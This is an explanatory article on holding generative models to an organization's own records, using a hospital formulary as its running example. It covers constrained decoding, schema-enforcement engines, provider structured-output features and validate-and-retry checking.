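# Using an organization's own data and schemas as safety constraints on generative models

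## What does it mean to hold a generative model to an organization's own records?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code or images in response to a request. A hospital might use one to draft drug orders, or a manufacturer to query its production data. An organization that uses a model in its own product or work is a deployer, as distinct from the developer that trained it. Most deployers already keep structured records of what exists and what they permit, such as a product catalog or a list of approved drugs. Holding a model to those records means using ordinary software to check its output against them, during generation or before anyone acts on the result, and to block whatever does not match.

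Databases have long used type, key and reference rules to reject bad entries. In an example from *Constraints*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, the database accepts an order only if its product number is already in the products table. Holding a generative model to an organization's records means applying the same idea to the model's output.

A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital, insurer or program approves for use. The running example is an invented hospital formulary with four entries: AB-250, AB-500, CD-250 and CD-500. The letters stand for the drug and the number for the strength of one tablet in milligrams. AB-875 looks as valid as the others, but it is not on the list.

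### How a model arrives at a code that does not exist

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next step. No part of this process involves looking anything up. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

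Suppose the text so far ends in "AB-". The model might give "500" a probability of 0.50, "250" 0.35 and "875" 0.10, since some real antibiotics come in 875 mg tablets. If the software picks in proportion to these made-up numbers, one order in ten will read AB-875. The model learned from its training data what drug codes look like and which strengths are common. Those patterns don't determine which codes are on this hospital's list, and the training data quite possibly never contained that list.

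Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of such errors. They compare generation with a task that is in some sense easier: sorting finished strings into valid and invalid, where half the test strings are valid and half are random errors. For a model fresh from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they prove that

generative error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

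where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The |V|/|E| term is tiny when wrong codes far outnumber right ones, and the paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. So a model that cannot tell valid strings from invalid ones must also generate invalid ones. Spelling follows patterns, and models seldom misspell. Birthdays follow none: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Code numbers are a lot like birthdays, because nothing about drug AB implies that the hospital stocks it at 250 and 500 but not at 875. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer no credit, so guessing pays.

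In *Template-as-Ontology*, Chethan (2026) of Siemens simulated six company operations, from aerospace to warehousing, and had the model Qwen3-32B fill in the arguments of 72 database queries. The model received field names and descriptions but no list of valid values. In 31 of the 72 calls (43%), it supplied an identifier that did not exist. Most were sensible names in the wrong convention, such as "Bonding-Station" for a station with the code S4. Four imitated the format of real codes, like BOND-VOID-002 where the real code is BND-VOID-001. The software always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause these errors.

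A further 27 calls returned no rows, and the model treated the empty result as "no data available", which is arguably worse than an error message. Chethan counts these 27 separately from the fabrications in the table but attributes them to invented identifiers in the text, which would make the true figure 58 of 72. When the field descriptions listed the valid values and the platform enforced the list, the number of inventions necessarily fell to zero. The experiment covers only one model, and a fairer baseline would have included the list in the prompt, so the 43% is best read as the fabrication rate when a deployer does nothing to prevent it.

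Larger models make up fewer solutions, but they improve less when the answer depends on whether a particular thing exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on programming requests that nobody could fulfil. When the request was impossible in principle or contradicted itself, the share of made-up solutions fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. When the request named a plausible software package or feature that did not exist, the share fell only from 88% to 61%. This second test is harsher than ordinary use because the user supplies the false name, and the study leaves out the leading labs' closed models. The pattern still fits the theory, because a larger model can learn the principles that make an algorithm impossible but can't work out from principles whether somebody has published a package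 called serde_ultra. Invented package names are also a security problem, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, and a developer who installs it then runs the attacker's code.

### The records a deployer holds

A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields a record has and which values each may take. The common format is JSON Schema, which can fix the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern a piece of text must match (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, *JSONSchemaBench*, 2025). A schema can also contain an enum, a field whose value must come from a fixed list, so the whole four-drug formulary fits inside a schema. Other records are too large to fit in one, or have a different form. The entries below are invented, apart from the drug code, which the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives as an example in its rule *Revising the National Drug Code Format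 and Drug Label Barcode Requirements* (2026).

| Record | One entry | An error it could block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema | "quantity" is a whole number from 1 to 90 | An order for "a few" tablets, or for 900 |
| Code list | National Drug Code 10010-001-01 | A billing claim with a drug code that nobody has assigned |
| Product catalog | Kettle, item 40817, $35, in stock | An offer of a kettle that the shop does not sell |
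| Formulary | AB-250 | An order for AB-875 |
| Parts database | Seal G-12 fits pump P-3 | A repair order that puts G-12 in pump P-4 |
| Knowledge graph | Orme Ltd – supplies – seal G-12 | An answer that attributes G-12 to another supplier |
| Written rule | Refunds after 30 days need a manager's approval | A chatbot's promise of a refund on day 45 |

Some of these records are easier to apply than others. Software can look up a code in a list directly. A knowledge graph stores entities and the named relations between them, usually with an ontology that formally describes which kinds of entities there are and how they may be related. To check a paragraph of prose against a knowledge graph, software first has to extract a claim from the paragraph, and it can make mistakes in doing so. A written rule is harder still to apply, because someone has to turn it into a condition on particular fields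 before a program can test anything against it.

### Four levels of validity

"Valid" can mean several things, and a record that ensures one may not help ensure the others. Suppose a doctor prescribes 250 mg of drug AB for a six-year-old, and the hospital reserves its 500 mg tablets for adults. The model has to produce the code for the order.

- Well-formed: the output has the right shape, here two capital letters, a hyphen and three digits. "AB 250 mg" fails.
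- Existing: the output names a real record. AB-875 has the right shape and fails.
- Eligible: the deployer's rules permit that record for this request. AB-500 is on the formulary and fails, because the patient is a child.
- Correct: the output is the right answer for this case. CD-250 is on the formulary, and the hospital allows it for children, but the doctor prescribed AB.

Only AB-250 passes all four.

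"Existing" means existing in the deployer's records. If this hospital's records don't list AB in 875 mg tablets, those tablets don't count as existing for an order there, even though some manufacturer may well sell them.

Usually, only a tiny fraction of well-formed codes refer to anything that exists. In the toy formulary, 676,000 codes have the right format and four exist. *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) reports a far smaller fraction for a search engine that Uber is building for its food delivery service. A model writes a whole page of stores and dishes as five-part codes, and about one in 10^10 well-formed codes names a real store or dish. When the researchers kept the page layout rules but removed the catalog, the model still produced properly formatted pages with all twenty store slots filled. None of the stores existed, which checking the format would not have revealed.

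The same is true of the National Drug Code, which every US pharmacy uses. A code has one segment for the company, one for the product and one for the package, and today it has ten digits in one of three formats. A few lines of software can test the format without any information about drugs, but they will pass almost any string of digits with hyphens in the right places. To find out whether a code belongs to a drug, the software has to check the FDA's listings. The format can also change while the drug stays the same. From March 2033 the FDA will require twelve digits, so 10010-001-01 will become 010010-0001-01, and a format test written in 2026 would reject the new code even though it is valid.

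Eligibility, unlike existence, depends on who is asking and when. Fang and colleagues give several examples: a store is eligible if it delivers to the customer's location, a video if its license covers the viewer's region, and a database table if the user has permission to read it. A deployer can often check eligibility against its own data, but it needs facts about the request as well as a list. It mostly can't use its records to check correctness. The formulary doesn't list what this doctor wants for this child; that information is in the prescription, if the doctor wrote it properly.

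### Where the records can act

The easiest place to apply the organization's records is the prompt. The deployer includes the formulary, or the relevant part of it, and adds an instruction to use only those codes. This helps, sometimes a lot, but it does not eliminate the error. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on picking primary-care codes from search results, and most returned valid ones. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which putting valid package names in the prompt only reduced one coding model's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24%. *Zero-MELO* (2026), a study of gesture recognition in video, used a prompt that listed the labels and told the model to use them exactly, but between 0.79% and 7.89% of clips still received at least one label that was not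 on the list. That count is strict because it includes any difference in wording, and the two models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are old by now.

Training a model on the list reduces the number of labels it produces from outside the list, but doesn't eliminate them. The largest generative model in *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) was trained on examples with a fixed set of labels, and still produced labels outside that set in 100 of 39,172 cases (0.26%). These included "shipping-issue", which a reader would mistake for a real label.

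An organization can also apply its records during generation. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break a stated rule, so after "AB-" the model can continue only with 250 or 500. OpenAI sells this as Structured Outputs and promises in its documentation that no invalid enum value will appear, except when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or the output is cut off at its length limit.

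The deployer can also wait until the output is complete, then have a program look up the code in the formulary and reject the order if the code is missing. Both methods rely on the list of real names being finite, which Liu and colleagues stress in the case of software packages. A program can therefore always decide whether a given name is on the list, whereas most factual claims have no such list to be checked against.

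Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, compared putting records in the prompt with enforcing the same records during generation. The models wrote code that calls web services, and the records were the services' specifications, which list the addresses, methods and arguments each service accepts. The models hallucinated less when the prompt included the relevant parts of the specification. Enforcing the specification during generation eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. However, when the task already supplied the right address, including the specification in the prompt led models to add unrequested arguments, and average correctness on the synthetic test set fell by 3%.

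A prompt cannot guarantee anything because it shifts token probabilities, perhaps a very long way, without setting any of them to zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a model that gives every string a positive probability will, with positive probability, produce false ones. Say that listing the four codes in the prompt cuts AB-875 from one order in ten to one in ten thousand. A hospital group with 50,000 orders a month would still get about five orders with that code, with no way to tell which five. Constrained decoding sets the code's probability to zero. A lookup afterwards leaves the probability unchanged but stops the order before it reaches the pharmacy. Both methods give a guarantee, and not merely a low error rate, because neither result depends on the model's size, its training or the wording of the request.

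The guarantee covers only what the rule tests, in the fields where the software applies it. A format check lets AB-875 through, and so does a formulary check on the "drug" field if the model writes the code in a free-text comment. The two methods also differ in how visible the model's mistakes are. A failed lookup produces a rejected order, which a pharmacist can see and ask about. Constrained decoding makes a model that would have written AB-875 write AB-250 or AB-500 instead, so nothing is rejected and the order looks like any other.

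## How does a schema restrict a model while it writes?

To enforce a schema by constrained decoding, software has to know at every step which tokens would break the schema. Working this out is the hard part, because the answer changes after each token and the software has only milliseconds to find it.

### From schema to mask

The hospital's schema for a drug order might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
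  "properties": {
    "drug": { "enum": ["AB-250", "AB-500", "CD-250", "CD-500"] }
  },
  "required": ["drug"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It describes a record with a single field, "drug", whose value must be one of the four codes. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every text the schema accepts. If we ignore optional spaces, two rules are enough:

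```
order = '{"drug":"' code '"}'
code  = 'AB-250' | 'AB-500' | 'CD-250' | 'CD-500'
```

A parser, a program that matches text against a grammar, tracks the output's position in the grammar as the model writes. At each step it produces a mask, which lists the tokens allowed or blocked at that point. A token is allowed only if the text can still become a complete valid output once it is added. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a valid token as one that leads to a live state, a position from which some path leads to a finished output. For example, if no code on the organization's list starts with "AB-8", the mask blocks the token "8" after "AB-".

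Let x be the text so far and P(v | x) the model's probability for token v. Let m(v | x) be 1 if the mask allows v and 0 if it doesn't. The constrained probability is

P′(v | x) = m(v | x) · P(v | x) / Σᵤ [m(u | x) · P(u | x)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The multiplication by a mask of ones and zeros follows Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*. In practice the software sets the blocked tokens' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, to minus infinity. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, point out, this leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged.

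The table shows one order from start to finish, using a toy vocabulary of twelve tokens: the ten shown, plus `875` and `Sure`.

| Step | Text so far | Tokens the mask allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (nothing) | `{"` |
| 2 | `{"` | `drug` |
| 3 | `{"drug` | `":"` |
| 4 | `{"drug":"` | `AB`, `CD` |
| 5 | `{"drug":"AB` | `-` |
| 6 | `{"drug":"AB-` | `250`, `500` |
| 7 | `{"drug":"AB-500` | `"}` |
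| 8 | `{"drug":"AB-500"}` | the marker that ends the output |

At step 1 the mask blocks `Sure`, which a chatty model might otherwise have started with. At step 6 the model's probabilities, invented for this example, were 0.50 for 500, 0.35 for 250, 0.10 for 875 and 0.05 for everything else combined. The mask allows only 500 and 250, whose probabilities add up to 0.85. Dividing each by 0.85 gives 500 about 0.59 and 250 about 0.41, while 875 gets 0. This preserves the ratio between 500 and 250, but rescaling one token at a time can still distort the odds between complete answers.

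The model has a choice only at steps 4 and 6. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom by adding the base-2 logarithms of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Here the total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, just enough to pick one of four codes. A single unconstrained token from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 17 bits. Where only one continuation is allowed, the software can save time by filling it in ahead of the model, and some engines (the programs that compute masks) can return the whole forced string at once, as *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes.

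### Finite-state machines and stacks

A finite-state machine, a very simple kind of parser, is enough for the four codes. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads characters, and its current state is its only memory. Regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, describe exactly the patterns that such machines can recognize. The expression `(AB|CD)-(250|500)` matches every code in the formulary.

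Willard and Louf give an example with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine blocks only "A". If the model picks ".2", the machine moves to a state that doesn't allow a second decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. The machine doesn't have to reread the number, because the state already records that it contains a decimal point.

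A finite-state machine stops working when records can contain records of the same kind to any depth. In a parts database, an assembly may contain smaller assemblies, which may contain others, and every opening bracket needs its own closing bracket. A machine with 50 states can't keep count of 60 open brackets. A parser for such data needs a stack, which is a list. The parser adds an entry when it enters a nested record and removes that entry when it leaves. The top entry shows where the parser is now, and the entries below show where it must return. Computer scientists use the term "context-free" for grammars that need a stack.

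OpenAI chose context-free grammars because they can express recursive schemas, which finite-state machines can't. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a schema for a web page in which every element can contain further elements of the same type. A finite-state machine can handle nesting to a fixed depth, because a programmer can write out each level as separate states. Dong and colleagues accordingly say that regular expressions can handle JSON schemas, but not JSON in general, where lists can nest without limit.

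Software can compute the mask for every state of a finite-state machine in advance, because the number of states is finite. A stack can grow without limit, so software can't compute a mask in advance for every situation that could arise.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars are made of characters and symbols, such as a field name or a colon, but models write in tokens, whose boundaries come from the statistics of text rather than from any grammar. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, give the example of the program fragment `foo(x="bar")`. A conventional parser splits it into `foo`, `(`, `x`, `=`, `"bar"` and `)`. A model might write it as `foo`, `(`, `x`, `="`, `ba`, `r` and `")`. The token `="` contains both an operator and the string's opening quotation mark, and the string spans four tokens.

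The toy order has the same problem at step 3, where the token `":"` ends the field name, supplies the colon and opens the value. Real vocabularies also contain such tokens. Moskal, Nori and colleagues show in *LLGuidance* that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits an ordinary JSON record into pieces that include `{"`, `":"` and `","`.

Allowing only tokens that line up with the grammar's symbols can make the output worse, as Koo and colleagues note. So the engine has to follow each candidate token character by character, sometimes through several rules and several changes to the stack. A token can also stop in the middle of a symbol. In Willard and Louf's example, a conventional parser would treat the "f" in the Python text "def f" as a complete function name, but the next token may be `oo(`, which completes the name "foo" and opens the bracket after it. An engine that considers one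 symbol at a time can get such cases wrong, and Dong and colleagues report this weakness in an early version of Willard and Louf's software.

Koo and colleagues solved this by building a machine that turns tokens into characters and combining it with the machine that checks characters, so that the combined machine reads tokens directly. For example, if a pattern requires "foo" one or more times and then "d", the single token "food" can supply both the last "foo" and the "d". The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways ("foo", or "f" and "oo"), and the combined machine accepts them all. This method compiled constraints about 7,000 times faster than the earlier one, and the same construction extends to machines with a stack.

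All of this assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in positions in any order, which leaves gaps in the unfinished text. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has to sample likely fillings for those gaps before it can apply a parser.

### Computing the mask in time

The obvious way to enforce a schema is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. Dong and colleagues measured this at 65.8 milliseconds per token for general JSON with a plain stack parser. Their test model, Llama 3.1 8B, took about 6 milliseconds to generate a token, so checking would have taken about ten times as long as generation. Vocabularies have also grown, which means more tokens to test at each step. Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000.

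Before generation starts, Outlines, the open-source library by Willard and Louf, goes through the vocabulary once for a given pattern and stores a table of the tokens that are legal in each state of the finite-state machine. During generation the engine only looks up the current state, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary is. When the pattern is complicated, the start is slow and the table is large.

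XGrammar, an engine by Dong and colleagues, extends this idea to stacks. It checks most tokens in advance, using only the top entry of the stack. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule require the rest of the stack. For Llama 3.1 and JSON, that was 1,134 tokens out of 128,000. Working out beforehand what can follow each rule reduced the number to 120. These and other improvements cut the time per mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. The engine also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so most of the remaining work adds no delay. Enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

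Microsoft Research's llguidance computes masks as the model writes instead of in advance. It stores the vocabulary as a trie, a tree of shared beginnings, so that one illegal character rules out every token that starts with it. Moskal and colleagues report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask and a startup time of 2 milliseconds. They put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token. Masks that allow very few tokens are quick to compute, and a shortcut handles most of those that allow nearly all tokens, such as masks inside a quoted string. About 1.6% of the masks in their benchmark fit neither description, and these took 24% of the total time.

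Agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other software, created a new difficulty because each request may come with a different set of tools. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could never reuse a complete grammar from an earlier request, but it could reuse 95.6% of the parts. XGrammar-2 therefore stores parts and computes most masks only when generation reaches the position that needs them. It compiled a set of tools in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. Overall, generation was at most 6% slower than without constraints.

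The rival teams' speed measurements don't agree. Moskal and colleagues found that XGrammar's preparation often took seconds and sometimes minutes. The XGrammar-2 team measured llguidance at about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 in another, far above the 50 that llguidance's developers report. The two teams used different grammars, and engine speed is sensitive to the grammar, so I would not rank the engines by these numbers. A deployer with unusual schemas should probably time the engines on those schemas and its own hardware.

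Work on speed has continued through 2026:

- Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, replaced the separate tests for each token with a single check of the stack. This made masks up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas and up to 700 times faster for programming languages, at the price of long preparation for complex grammars.
- *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) groups tokens that the grammar treats alike and tests one from each group, for speedups of up to about 75 times when a server handles many requests together.
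- *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) deals with grammars that gain new rules while the model is already writing.

None of this matters for a four-drug formulary. It matters for a deployer with hundreds of tools or a separate schema for each customer.

### How the feature reached commercial interfaces

JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, makes a model produce valid JSON but doesn't make it follow a particular schema. A model asked for a formulary code could still reply `{"medicine":"penicillin"}`. Developers used prompts and retries to get output that matched their schemas.

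On August 6, 2024, OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, which promises output that matches the developer's schema. With training alone, its newest model at the time, a version of GPT-4o, scored 93% on OpenAI's benchmark of complex schemas, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. According to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had switched to llguidance for this feature by May 2025.

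Anthropic followed in November 2025, judging by the date in the beta version's name, and the feature has since left beta. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same mechanism, in which the service compiles the schema into a grammar and uses it to restrict which tokens the model can produce. Amazon offers the feature on Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers.

All three companies also apply the constraint to tool calls. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing its name and arguments. The developer turns on the constraint by marking the tool as "strict". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that expects a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might supply "two", or the text "2" instead of the number 2, and the booking program may crash.

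| Feature | What the provider promises | Exceptions it documents | Delay for a new schema |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, JSON mode | Valid JSON | Not stated here | None from a schema |
| OpenAI, Structured Outputs | A match with the schema, including required fields and enum values | Refusals; output cut off at the length limit | Usually under 10 seconds, up to a minute (at launch) |
| Anthropic, structured outputs | A match with the schema | Refusals; output cut off; capitalization of enum values | Varies; the service gives up after 180 seconds |
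| Anthropic, strict tool use | Arguments that match the tool's schema, and the name of a tool that exists | Capitalization of enum values | Same compiler as above |
| Amazon Bedrock | A match with the schema or tool definition | Output cut off | Up to about 90 seconds |

Anthropic and Amazon both keep a compiled grammar for 24 hours, so only the first request with a given schema is slow. The figures for Bedrock come from AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*.

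When an organization puts its records into an enum, Claude may return them with different capitalization. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", for example, Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" without any error message. Software that looks up exact codes would then fail to find the value in the organization's database, even though the schema was supposed to guarantee it. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values, and to avoid lists in which two entries differ only in capitalization.

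Anthropic also warns against putting protected health information in a schema, because it stores compiled schemas separately from prompts and gives them weaker protection. A hospital following this advice can use an enum to list drug names but not patient names.

### What the guarantee covers

If the engine is exact and none of the documented exceptions applies, every finished output follows the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that this doesn't guarantee that generation finishes or that the content is right. For example, an order that hits the length limit may be cut off at `{"drug":"AB-`.

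A schema can also prevent the model from writing a code that doesn't exist, if the deployer lists every valid code in an enum. A schema that specified only the format of the codes would allow AB-875, which fits the format but isn't a real code. Providers limit the size and complexity of schemas, so a deployer with a large catalog can't list every code.

Many schemas list the legal values for some fields and leave others open. OpenAI's launch announcement includes a tool that searches a company's orders. Its schema lists the one table the model may search and the seven columns it may retrieve, so the model can't name any others in those fields. But in the conditions that filter the orders, both the column name and the comparison value can be any text. The model could filter on a column that doesn't exist. It could also search for orders with the status "completed" when the database only uses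 "fulfilled", and the search would return no results, much like the queries with invented identifiers in Chethan's simulated factories.

A deployer can sometimes enforce eligibility too, by changing the list for each request. For the six-year-old, the hospital's software could send a schema that contains only AB-250 and CD-250, and the mask would block the adult tablets. Two age groups require compiling only two schemas, but if every customer needs a different list, the compile times above can cause significant delays.

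## How much of a real schema can be enforced, and what has to be checked afterwards?

The hospital's schema for a drug order had one field. Real schemas often have dozens or hundreds, with rules about ranges, lengths, patterns and optional parts, and no engine supports everything JSON Schema can express. A deployer has to find out which of its rules the engine enforces, then check the finished output against the rest.

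### Accepting a schema and enforcing it

Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench from 9,558 schemas that people had written for real software. Most came from public GitHub repositories. Others described functions for models to call, the Washington Post's content format, or settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers.

The benchmark distinguishes declared coverage from empirical coverage, which a provider's feature list tends to conflate. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine processes without rejecting them or crashing. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model's output then satisfies the schema. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how far a deployer can trust an engine that has accepted the deployer's schema. An ideal test would check whether the engine allows exactly the outputs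 that the schema allows, but there are infinitely many outputs to test.

The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which produced one output per schema. Compilation and generation each had a 40-second limit. OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so their rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Each cell gives declared coverage, then empirical coverage, in percent.

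| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

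The choice of engine hardly matters for function calls, but it does for the largest schemas in the table. OpenAI rejected 91% of these and produced valid output for essentially all the rest, while XGrammar accepted 69% but produced valid output for only 28% of the full set. XGrammar's behavior is arguably worse for safety, even though its coverage is three times as high. Developers get an error message immediately when an engine rejects a schema, but they get no warning when it accepts a schema and enforces only part of it, so invalid output, such as a bad order, turns up later.

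Some of the gap between the two numbers comes from the time limits, especially for Outlines, which often needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for lists and enums. A separate test measured the engines without the model or the time limits, using the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has valid and invalid examples for each feature of the language. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid example in 38 of 43 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

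These rankings are less useful than they look because Moskal and Nori, who co-wrote the benchmark, also develop llguidance, the engine inside Guidance, and because the engine versions date from late 2024. On simpler tasks, invalid output is largely no longer a problem. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small models on 14 hand-written tasks. Outlines and XGrammar each raised schema validity to 100% for every model, from as low as 79% without constraints.

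### Checking afterwards covers more schemas

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested a much simpler method on the same 9,558 schemas. The model writes freely, and an ordinary validator checks the output against the full schema. If the output fails, the software sends the error messages back to the model and asks again, up to five times.

| Model | Provider's structured output | Free writing, first try | Free writing, after retries |
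| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2%, 1.7 s | 86% | 94%, 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9%, 1.9 s | 91% | 98%, 3.1 s |

Overall, *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports 95% coverage for this loop, typically for 1 to 3 extra seconds per schema. Most of the advantage exists before any retry, since GPT-5 nano followed 86% of the schemas on the first attempt without any constraint. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones probably need fewer retries.

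The benchmark counts each schema once, so its figures of 50% and 95% are not the success rates a deployer should expect from the two methods. A deployer usually has a few schemas and sends each of them thousands of requests, so it can test in an afternoon whether the provider supports them. If the provider does, constrained decoding gives valid output every time, apart from the documented exceptions, while a method with a 95% success rate would still fail on some requests. The benchmark result matters for deployers whose schemas the provider rejects, and such rejections are common. Lee and colleagues also note that models have seen enormous amounts of JSON in training, so they might do worse at free writing in an organization's private format.

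### Why the engines fall short

Part of the gap between a schema and what can be enforced is theoretical. A context-free grammar can match brackets, but it can't in general compare one part of a text with another. JSON Schema has rules that require such comparisons, for example the rule that all items in a list must differ. It also has conditional rules, where the value of one field determines what another may contain.

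Lee and colleagues also say that a grammar cannot enforce numeric limits, multiples or minimum lengths, which seems too pessimistic. The rule "a whole number from 1 to 90" can be written as the short regular expression `[1-9]|[1-8][0-9]|90`. The obstacle to enforcing such ranges was engineering effort, and OpenAI now enforces them.

A schema's size also limits what can be enforced. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, because the engine must allow for the field being present or absent. In the worst case, twenty optional fields would multiply that part by about a million. Tokens that cross grammar boundaries also cause problems, and some engines haven't implemented everything a grammar could handle.

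Developers have reason to leave rare features for later, since few schemas use them. In a count of about 10,200 schemas, Geng and colleagues found 3,898 with an enum and 1,217 with a limit on a whole number, but only 63 with an "if" rule. Recent research software still has gaps in schema support. In their 2026 work on parser stacks, Li and colleagues had to rewrite six test schemas into equivalents their converter could handle. They could not convert five others, and for those they enforced only valid JSON.

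### What the main providers enforce now

The providers have extended their schema support since JSONSchemaBench. Google, for example, added numeric limits, alternatives and recursive references (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*). The table is based on current documentation, including Google's *Structured outputs* and *Generate structured outputs* from Databricks, a data platform that resells access to several models.

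| Provider | "Quantity from 1 to 90" | Size of lists | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Enforced, except on fine-tuned models | 1,000 enum values per schema | 5,000 fields; 10 levels of nesting; every field required |
| Anthropic | Not supported | No figure published | 20 strict tools; 24 optional fields; 16 fields with alternative types; no recursion |
| Google | Enforced | No figure published | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |
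| Databricks | Not stated | Not stated | 64 fields; no patterns or alternatives; length limits not enforced |

OpenAI also limits the combined length of the values in a single enum to 15,000 characters once there are more than 250 of them, so a field that uses the full 1,000 values can average at most 15 characters per value. That is enough for twelve-character drug codes but not for most full drug names with strength and form. The cap on the number of values used to be 500, and one developer learned of it only from an error message after submitting 520 (forum thread, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*).

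Anthropic's service doesn't support numeric ranges in a schema and returns an error if a developer sends one directly. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the range into the field's description, where it becomes a hint to the model. Only some of these helpers then check the finished output against the original schema. With one that doesn't, a hospital could write "maximum: 90", see no error, and still receive an order for 900 tablets.

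The model doesn't produce valid output when it refuses or reaches its length limit, and at OpenAI a content filter can also stop it partway. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic returns them with the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will try to read the refusal as a drug order. The program has to check the stated reason for stopping before it reads the output.

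OpenAI warns that if the input has nothing to do with the schema, the model will still try to fill the schema and may invent values. For example, if the schema requires a drug code, the model may invent one for a doctor's note that contains no prescription, and the error is hard to notice. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, but the schema has to allow them.

### Validate and retry

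docs.rs' *embacle 0.14.4* documents the usual loop as one open-source library implements it. Applied to the hospital, it runs as follows.

1. The software adds the schema to the model's instructions and asks for an order.
2. It extracts the JSON from the model's reply.
3. A validator compares the JSON with the schema and lists each violation with its location, such as "quantity: 900 exceeds the maximum of 90".
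4. If there are violations, the software appends the list to the conversation and asks again.
5. After a fixed number of failures it stops and returns an error. At a hospital, a pharmacist should then take over.

A simpler version discards the bad output and asks again without including an error message. Lee and colleagues found that including the message changed results by less than one percentage point on most of their data sets, but added about 4 to 6 points on schemas with more than 100 fields.

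Retries reduce failures quickly if the tries fail independently. If each try fails with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability pⁿ, so a 10% failure rate falls to 1% after two tries and 0.1% after three.

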